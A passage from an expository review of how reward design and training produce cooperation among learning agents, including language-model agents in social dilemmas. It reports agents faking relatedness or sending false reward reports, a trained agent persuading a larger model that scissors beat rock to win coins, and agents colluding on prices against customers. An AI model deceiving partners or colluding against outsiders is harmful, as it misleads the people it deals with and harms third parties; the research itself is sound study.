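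Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, sets the payments by comparing rewards. When an agent does at least as well as it expected, it sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reward it was sent. DRIVE then adds the lowest reply an agent received to that agent's reward, and subtracts the lowest reply a neighbour sent from that neighbour's reward.

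Suppose that one agent keeps exploiting another in the game with b = 3 and c = 1. The defector reports 3, and the cooperator, whose average is −1, replies with −4. The defector ends up with −1 and the cooperator with 3, so the two have swapped rewards:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 3 |
| Agent defects | −1 | 0 |

Cooperating is now better in both columns, and multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change this.

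The full swap happens only if the exploitation lasts. If the two agents have been cooperating and one defects once, the other's average is still close to 2, so it replies with about −1. The defector then gets 2 in that round, the same as if it had cooperated.

The experiments covered a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Coins with two and four agents, and Harvest with twelve. Altmann and colleagues trained every method 20 times in each game, for 4,000 rounds of training with 10 episodes each. They compared a run with constant rewards to four schedules:

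- Rewards rose steadily until they were about five times as large.
- Rewards shrank steadily to about 2 per cent of their original size.
- Rewards started at ten times their usual size and increased in steps.
- Rewards rose and fell in waves while shrinking overall, and came close to zero three times.

With constant rewards, MATE and DRIVE were about equally cooperative in the larger games, with DRIVE slightly ahead in four-player Coins and MATE in Harvest. When rewards changed, DRIVE kept its level of cooperation under the first three schedules. Under the fourth, cooperation dipped whenever the rewards nearly vanished, then recovered. MATE withstood the changes only in Harvest with steadily rising rewards. In the other cases, it sometimes ended up less cooperative than agents that gave each other no incentives. LIO, a method in which agents learn how large an incentive to give each other,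 coped with all four schedules in four-player Coins but did much worse in the other games.

MATE failed when rewards grew because its 1-point tokens were then too small to remove the temptation to defect. That doesn't explain its failures when rewards shrank, since the tokens were then more than large enough. Perhaps they became so large compared with the game's rewards that agents mainly learned to collect tokens.

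The comparison with inequity aversion is less informative because that baseline was too weak even before the rewards changed. Altmann and colleagues set the guilt weight to 0.05, the value that had worked best in Cleanup and Harvest, where it was applied to running totals of reward. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent −1, and a lone defector gets 0 while its partner gets −3. The guilt penalty for being 3 points ahead is only 0.15, so defecting is still better than cooperating. The weight would have to exceed 1/3 to change that, whatever the scale of the rewards.

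Nobody appears to have run the same test on inclusive rewards. An agent with these rewards gains by helping when hb > c, and neither multiplying b and c by five nor adding a constant to every payoff changes that condition. Cooperation based on a fixed weight on relatives' rewards should therefore survive all the changes that Altmann and colleagues tried, except when the rewards nearly vanish.

A change in the ratio of b to c is harder to adapt to, and none of the four schedules included one. Suppose h = 0.5, c = 1 and b = 1.5, so agents learn to defect. Each then estimates that helping a defector is worth 0.5 × 1.5 − 1 = −0.25. If b later doubles to 3, helping becomes worth 0.5. But an agent that has stopped exploring never tries helping, so its estimate stays at −0.25 and it continues to defect. Rosseau and colleagues' agents explored less as training went on, so they might have this problem.

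### Fake relatives and false reports

Biologists have long discussed how an animal could cheat a system based on kinship. Their standard example is an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. The gene can spread because its carriers help each other. But suppose a mutant has the beard and doesn't help. If bearded animals meet at random and a share y of them are cheats, then with b = 3 and c = 1 the average payoffs are

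helper: 3(1 − y) − 1

cheat: 3(1 − y)

A cheat is always 1 point ahead, so cheats spread until nobody helps. Help directed at relatives is harder to exploit, because a cheat's relatives often carry the cheating gene too and so don't help the cheat.

Agents in Rosseau and colleagues' experiments cannot fake relatedness, because the program calculates it without error by comparing their genotypes directly. If agents had to report their own genotypes, an unrelated agent could claim to share 80 per cent of its partner's genes. The partner would then value helping it at 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4, although the correct value is −1.

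A cheat could claim a random genotype without knowing its partner's genes. With six genes of two variants each, and the same b and c, an agent does better by helping anyone who matches it on at least three genes. A random genotype would match on that many 66 per cent of the time. If the designer adjusted relatedness for chance matches, a partner would need at least five matches, and a random claim would succeed only 11 per cent of the time.

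Cheating is also possible with accurate genotypes. In this framework, genes affect behaviour only through the reward function, and the designer decides which agents get an inclusive reward. An agent with the same genotype as its partner but a purely selfish reward would be like a cheat with a real green beard. Its partner would get −1 + 3 = 2 points of inclusive reward for every round the cheat exploited it.

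Errors about rewards have a similar effect to errors about relatedness. If an agent perceives its partner's gain as k times its true size, it helps when hkb > c. With h = 0.5, b = 3 and c = 1, it stops helping when k falls below 2/3. A distant relative with h = 0.2 normally gets no help, but could get it by reporting twice its real gain. The relative has to exaggerate the difference that help makes, because if it added the same 10 points to every report, the agent would see the extra points whether it helped or not.

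The experiments that come closest to testing deception removed information rather than falsifying it. For example, cooperation in Cleanup collapsed when inequity-averse agents had to estimate each other's rewards from a limited view. In another experiment, parents that couldn't recognise their young fed them less selectively. Mistakes caused by missing information are likely to vary from one encounter to the next, while a lying agent would cause whichever error benefits it most.

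Altmann and colleagues analysed dishonesty in DRIVE mathematically but did not test it in an experiment. They argue that an agent gains no stable advantage by refusing to report its reward, since it gives up the benefits of the exchange. But in their own payoff table for two agents, a defector that stays silent keeps its 3 points, compared with 2 for cooperating. They acknowledge that no method based on self-reported rewards can punish an agent that always defects and never reports.

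False replies could do more damage because the lowest reply counts. One neighbour that replies with −100 would take 100 points from an honest agent and, by the same formula, gain 100 itself. But the rule also makes it harder for defectors to avoid punishment in larger groups, since one honest neighbour is enough to penalise a defector that reports its reward truthfully. Altmann and colleagues call false replies a weakness of the method and suggest random audits as a possible remedy.

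### Larger groups

An inclusive reward adds up the rewards of everyone an agent is related to, so the size of the group could affect it in two ways. Take a public goods game in which a contribution costs 1 point and adds 3 points to a pot that all N players share equally. If every pair of players has relatedness h, contributing changes an agent's inclusive reward by

−1 + (3/N) × [1 + h(N − 1)]

This is positive when h > (N/3 − 1)/(N − 1). The required relatedness is 0.17 in a group of five, 0.26 in a group of ten and 0.33 in a group of a hundred. It never exceeds 1/3, so close relatives have a reason to contribute in a group of any size.

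Agents have more trouble learning that contributing raises their reward in larger groups, because other players' rewards vary for reasons unrelated to the agent's own action. If these variations are independent, the noise they add grows with the square root of the number of other players. It is about five times as large with 100 players as with five, so an agent needs about 25 times as much experience to average it out. For h = 0.5, the gain from contributing also falls, from 0.8 points with five players to 0.52 with 100.

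Altmann and colleagues tested groups of two, four and twelve agents, but mostly in different games. Only Coins was tested with two group sizes, and DRIVE did well with both. In Melting Pot's results for Harvest, the number of defectors matters as well as the size of the group, though no test held the share of defectors constant while the group grew.

### Repeating the training

Two groups of agents with the same algorithm and rewards can learn different behaviour, because training involves chance. For example, Dong and colleagues found stable cooperation in one of three training runs when agents could also punish those who failed to punish. If a method leads to cooperation half the time, three runs have a one in eight chance of all succeeding and the same chance of all failing. With 20 runs, the measured success rate will usually be within about 11 percentage points of the true one.

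The 2021 Melting Pot scores come from one training run per algorithm in each game, and the 2022 scores come from three, so small differences between algorithms mean little. Implementation can also matter more than the choice of algorithm. The simplest of the three algorithms ranked last in 2021 and first in 2022, and Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason was a new component that adjusts for the size of the rewards. The large drops in prosocial agents' rewards are more convincing because they appeared with all three algorithms.

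Averages can also hide what happened in individual runs. If ten groups always cooperate and ten never do, the average rate of cooperation is 50 per cent, though no group cooperates half the time. A designer who wants to use one trained group needs to know how often training fails.

### Which tests have inclusive rewards faced?

The table covers Rosseau and colleagues' two experiments with prisoner's dilemmas on networks.

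| Test | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Different starting behaviour | Passed in the first experiment: agents ended up the same whether they began as cooperators, defectors or a mixture |
| Different ratios of benefit to cost | Passed: cooperation changed as the theory predicts, with new training for each ratio |
| Less contact with relatives | Cooperation declined, as the theory predicts |
| Unfamiliar partners | Not tested |
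| Selfish agents in the same population | Not tested |
| Payoffs that change during training | Not tested |
| Misread or faked relatedness | Not tested |
| Populations of other sizes | Not tested: both experiments had 64 agents |
| Variation between training runs | Not reported |

Experiments have put the inclusive reward through only the easiest of these tests, and it hasn't failed any of them. The agents in the first experiment can't be tested with unfamiliar partners without modification, because an agent has no table entry for a stranger and can't see the stranger's genes, so it can't decide whether to help. It would need to observe some sign of relatedness and learn a rule that also applies to new genotypes.

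In the second experiment, agents treat all their neighbours alike, so they would at least have a response to a newcomer, but a cooperator would help even a selfish one. At b = 3 and c = 1, an agent with nine cooperating neighbours earns 18 points per round. If a defector replaced one of them, the agent would earn 15, and the defector would gain 3 points from its help every round. Further learning would change nothing if the newcomer had the same genotype as the neighbour it replaced.

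Abrantes and colleagues' simulated families did face strangers, and outlasted families trained by an evolutionary algorithm. But they had learned to fight all outsiders, so strangers posed no threat to their cooperation. A selfish agent that the program labelled as a relative would have been a harder test. Researchers could run that test in either study by replacing a few trained agents with selfish ones that have the same genes.

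## Do populations of language-model agents come to cooperate?

Most of the agents described so far began by acting at random, with no knowledge of their games. An agent built on a large language model starts with a model that its developer has already trained to predict huge amounts of human text, then to follow instructions and behave acceptably. It can read the rules of a prisoner's dilemma in plain English, and its training text probably included the textbook solution and many stories about fairness, revenge and broken promises. If it cooperates on its first move, it can't have learned to do so from the game's rewards, whereas the sequence models that Weis and colleagues trained from scratch had to learn cooperation from those rewards.

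Many agents in a population may also be copies of one model. Copies with the same instructions tend to act alike, as biological relatives do, whereas Rosseau and colleagues' agents need not. If copies interacted mostly with each other and successful models spread, cooperation could spread as in Hamilton's theory, even though no copy's reward included another's.

Researchers have studied cooperation among language-model agents in three ways. They can change only the prompt, the text that describes the game and the agent's goal, while keeping the model fixed. They can also keep the model fixed but let successful agents pass their strategies on to new ones. Or they can train the model further by reinforcement learning, which changes its weights and therefore its behavior.

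### What fixed models do when told to maximise their own points

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, telling each model to maximise its own points. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and GPT-4o from May 2024. Two of the games were a prisoner's dilemma with b = 2 and c = 1 and a traveller's dilemma with numbers from 2 to 5. In the third, a public goods game, three players shared 1.5 points for each point contributed, so a contributor got back only half of what it gave. In the fourth, a trust game, one player decided whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. The models played in every combination, three times each.

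The five newer models defected almost every time, even against copies of themselves. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its points about 80 per cent of the time. Earlier studies had linked defection to training in step-by-step reasoning, but here the models without such reasoning defected too.

In a single round, defecting is the right way to follow the instruction, so the result mainly shows that the models understood the game and did as they were told. A different prompt could lead to different behaviour. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) warns that a prompt calling defection a great strategy would heavily bias an experiment. Moral language has a less reliable effect. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), models often failed to act morally when doing so lost them points, even though the prompt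 framed the game in explicitly moral terms.

### Giving selfish agents a reason to cooperate

Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. The simplest was repetition. After each round, the same players met again with probability 0.8, and they could see the last three rounds. This probability acts as a discount factor, so cooperating with a player who uses grim trigger is worthwhile only if the probability is at least c/b, which is 0.5 in this prisoner's dilemma.

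Under the reputation mechanism, agents changed partners every round and saw each new partner's recent record. A fuller version also showed them how that partner's previous partners had behaved.

A mediator is a program that plays for any agent that delegates its decision to it. It might cooperate if both agents delegate and defect otherwise. An agent that delegates then gets 2 points if its partner also delegates, and can't be exploited if its partner refuses.

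Finally, agents could sign a contract to pay one another depending on what they did. Suppose a player that defects against a cooperator has to pay it 1.5 points. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 1.5 |
| Agent defects | 1.5 | 1 |

Cooperating now earns 0.5 more in both columns, and any payment above 1 point would remove the dilemma. The agents had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each proposed one, and the group voted on which to use.

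The table shows average payoffs across the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The right-hand column shows the averages after a 1,000-step simulation in which models that earn more than average take up a growing share of the population.

| Mechanism | Six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
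| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection made cooperation rarer when there was no mechanism to support it, and nearly universal when there was repetition, a mediator or a contract. Part of the improvement came from removing agents that played badly. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes worked out which action was best and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". But the simulation could only select among six existing models and could not produce a new agent that had learned to exploit the others, so the scores near 1 don't show that cooperation would survive such an agent.

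The contract scores also average over large differences between agents. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had simply cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Payments let one agent collect part of another's gain, so a group can do well while some of its members do badly, as in Cleanup.

Reputation worked poorly, although in theory it can support full cooperation in these games. Agents defected against 80 to 100 per cent of partners that had defected in the previous round, as they should. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so a good record brought little benefit. Giving agents more information made things worse.

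Reputation may work better when agents judge one another in words. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, studied a donation game in which one agent can give up c so that another gains b, and the two never meet again. They proved that if only those two agents see what happened, defection is the only stable outcome for selfish agents. If the recipient can tell everyone, cooperation can be stable when the discount factor γ is at least c/b, the same condition as for grim trigger between two players.

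Without gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never donated in the version with no fixed end. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite donated 8 per cent of the time and GPT-4o mini 36 per cent. Gossip, in which agents could choose among five tones of approval or criticism, increased cooperation, and the agents gradually stopped helping persistent defectors. Reasoning models tended to donate when their reputation made it worthwhile and to refuse otherwise, while chat models sometimes donated when they had nothing to gain. The agents also reviewed their experience after each round, and the prompt could include an explanation of the game's equilibria, so gossip may not account for the whole difference from *CoopEval*.

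### Strategies handed down through generations

Strategies can evolve while the model stays the same. In an early experiment, Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave 12 agents 10 units each and had them play 12 rounds of a donor game. The donor could give away any amount, and the recipient got twice that. No pair met twice, but donors saw how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, and how the recipient's partner in that turn had behaved before then. After each game, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

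The researchers ran each model five times, and all the agents in a run used the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's populations became much more cooperative in three runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash's sometimes improved and then collapsed, and GPT-4o's became slightly less generous in all five. One first-generation GPT-4o strategy began by donating 20 per cent, and one from the tenth generation began with 6 per cent. The corresponding Claude strategies began with 40 and 62 per cent, and the later one gave less to agents that had donated little.

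Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs enough generosity at the start to become cooperative. In Claude's three successful runs, first-generation agents gave away 50 to 54 per cent on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold. If one exists, newer models may start below it, since several in *CoopEval* often defected in the first round even when they knew the game might continue.

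The researchers also let donors spend some of their own units to take away twice as many from the recipient. This option helped Claude somewhat, although Claude punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Gemini punished in 14 per cent and became poorer.

Selection may not have caused Claude's improvement. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, so Claude may tend to write a more generous strategy whenever it revises an old one. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this possibility. To test it, researchers could choose the survivors at random and see whether generosity still rises.

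Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran a control of this kind, though their agents solved arithmetic problems and had no opportunity to cooperate. Each population had 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different prompts. Agents that went bankrupt were replaced by new ones with altered versions of a successful agent's prompt. When wrong answers lost money, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. When agents instead paid for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, because agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully. In the control, where survival was random, accuracy still drifted from 38 to 67 per cent. That change was not statistically significant in ten runs, but its size shows why a study of generosity needs the same control.

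The agents in this market knew nothing about the payments and got no feedback, so they couldn't have planned any of these changes. Cooperation could disappear in the same way. If agents that consider their partners' interests also write longer answers, a market that charges for length would remove them even if nobody wanted less cooperation.

### Fine-tuning with moral rewards

Further training can change a model's behaviour without any reminder in the prompt. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with several reward functions. One rewarded the model for its own points. A utilitarian reward added up both players' points, equivalent to an inclusive reward with h = 1. A deontological reward, based on duty rather than results, penalised the model for defecting against a partner that had cooperated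 in the previous round.

The two moral rewards encourage different behaviour towards a defector. A utilitarian agent that considers only the current round will keep helping one, like the prosocial agents described earlier. The deontological penalty applies only when an agent defects against a partner that has just cooperated. If a designer subtracts this penalty, p, from the agent's own points, the agent loses p − c by defecting in that case, and gains c by defecting against a partner that has just defected. If p is greater than c, its best policy for the current round is therefore tit-for-tat.

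Moral rewards could also undo selfish training. A model that had learned to defect for its own points became more cooperative when Tennant and colleagues switched to a moral reward.

They then tested their models on four other two-player games. Some of the moral strategies carried over, but not in every case. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that the test games were too similar to the training game to prove that the models had learned a general principle. A model might have learned only that one of the two actions is usually the good one. To check this, researchers need games in which the action that helped the partner in training now hurts the partner. In those games, a model that had learned to raise the total payoff would switch actions instead of repeating the one it had learned to favor.

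*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a simpler method that doesn't use reinforcement learning. The researchers calculated what a selfish player and a moral one would do in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, and trained GPT-4o to imitate these choices.

### Training several models together

Cooperative habits from a model's original training can disappear when models learn together. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three two-player dilemmas. When each agent learned from its own reward, every model ended up playing greedily, although all of them had started out more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma.

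In Trust-and-Split, the most demanding game, two agents divide ten coins. Each round, each agent gets a private rock, paper or scissors hand. Each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The agents exchange messages, and then each asks for a number of coins. If both ask for all ten, they get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. If they are honest and give every coin to the agent that values it more, they average 50.

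Piche and colleagues compared agents trained on their own reward, agents trained on the sum of both agents' rewards, and agents trained with a method called Advantage Alignment. The table shows average points per round.

| Training | With its own kind | Against a greedy agent | What the greedy agent earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
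| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the summed reward did almost perfectly together but were easy to exploit, like the prosocial agents in Melting Pot. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment lost some of the benefit of cooperation but were much harder to exploit.

The method is based on advantages. An action's advantage for an agent is how much better the agent does after it than it would on average. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment instead uses

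A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k), summed over the earlier steps k < t

where A₁ is the agent's own advantage, A₂ is its partner's, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum measures how well things have gone for the agent recently. It works like a weight on the partner's interests that can change sign.

Suppose an action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner, and βγ is 0.5. If the sum is 2, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 2, so the agent becomes more likely to help. If the sum is −2, the total is −4, so the agent becomes less likely to help. Unlike an agent that uses a fixed weight, such as relatedness, this agent can therefore learn to help a partner when the relationship has gone well and to stop when it hasn't.

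Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to beat a fixed opponent. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to a low level of reasoning, the new agent learned to claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and the larger model accepted this. Against an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the new agent learned to cooperate, because that earned it the most.

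These results depend on a cooperative training setup, because each agent needs its partner's advantages during training, though not afterwards. Two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy play. With the same settings, all three runs on Olmo 3, a model from another family, broke down and the model produced malformed text. The researchers didn't test groups of more than two agents.

Training on a badly chosen series of games can leave agents worse off than no training. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that one such curriculum lowered agents' payoffs by more than 27 per cent. It began with games in which defection was the only stable outcome, and agents went on expecting defection in games where they could have cooperated. An autocurriculum might have the same problem if agents mostly meet defectors early on.

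Training can also make models better at understanding others without making them kinder. An agent could use that understanding to find trustworthy partners or easy victims. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained agents on games such as Avalon, where some players hide which side they are on. The agents became good at working out hidden roles and predicting what others would do, but how their social behaviour changed depended on the reward.

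### When cooperation harms outsiders

All these experiments count cooperation as a success because they consider only the players' rewards. But people outside the game may be better off if the players defect. Two shops that both keep their prices high are cooperating, and their customers pay more. Vallinder and Hughes warn that agents could collude in this way, as do Tewolde and colleagues. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Tian in which agents in a simulated market coordinated their prices after another language model had written strategic guidance for them.

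The mechanisms that support useful cooperation would support a cartel just as well. Sellers could use a contract to fine a shop for cutting its prices, and gossip to warn each other about that shop.

Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma with b = 3 and c = 1, an outsider loses 2.5 points each time one agent helps the other. If both agents help, they gain 4 points between them and the outsider loses 5, so the three together are 1 point worse off. Repetition, mediators and contracts would still lead the agents to help each other, because neither agent's payoff includes the outsider's loss. Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian reward would also leave it out, since it adds up only the players' points.

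An inclusive reward does count the outsider, but only in proportion to its relatedness, h₀. An agent gains by helping its partner when

hb − c − 2.5h₀ > 0

If the two agents are copies, h is 1 and the condition becomes 2 > 2.5h₀, so they will harm any outsider that shares less than 80 per cent of their genes. Some of the agents described earlier behaved much like this. In Abrantes and colleagues' work, families of agents spared their relatives and attacked everyone else, and two of Baker's agents in Oasis kept a third away from the food.

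More selfish agents wouldn't necessarily protect outsiders either. Piche and colleagues mention web crawlers that competed to download training data and overloaded some small code-hosting sites. Vallinder and Hughes leave open how to build agents that cooperate when it benefits people but refuse to collude against them. Experiments could start to address this by including a party that can't act in the game and reporting its reward alongside the players' total.
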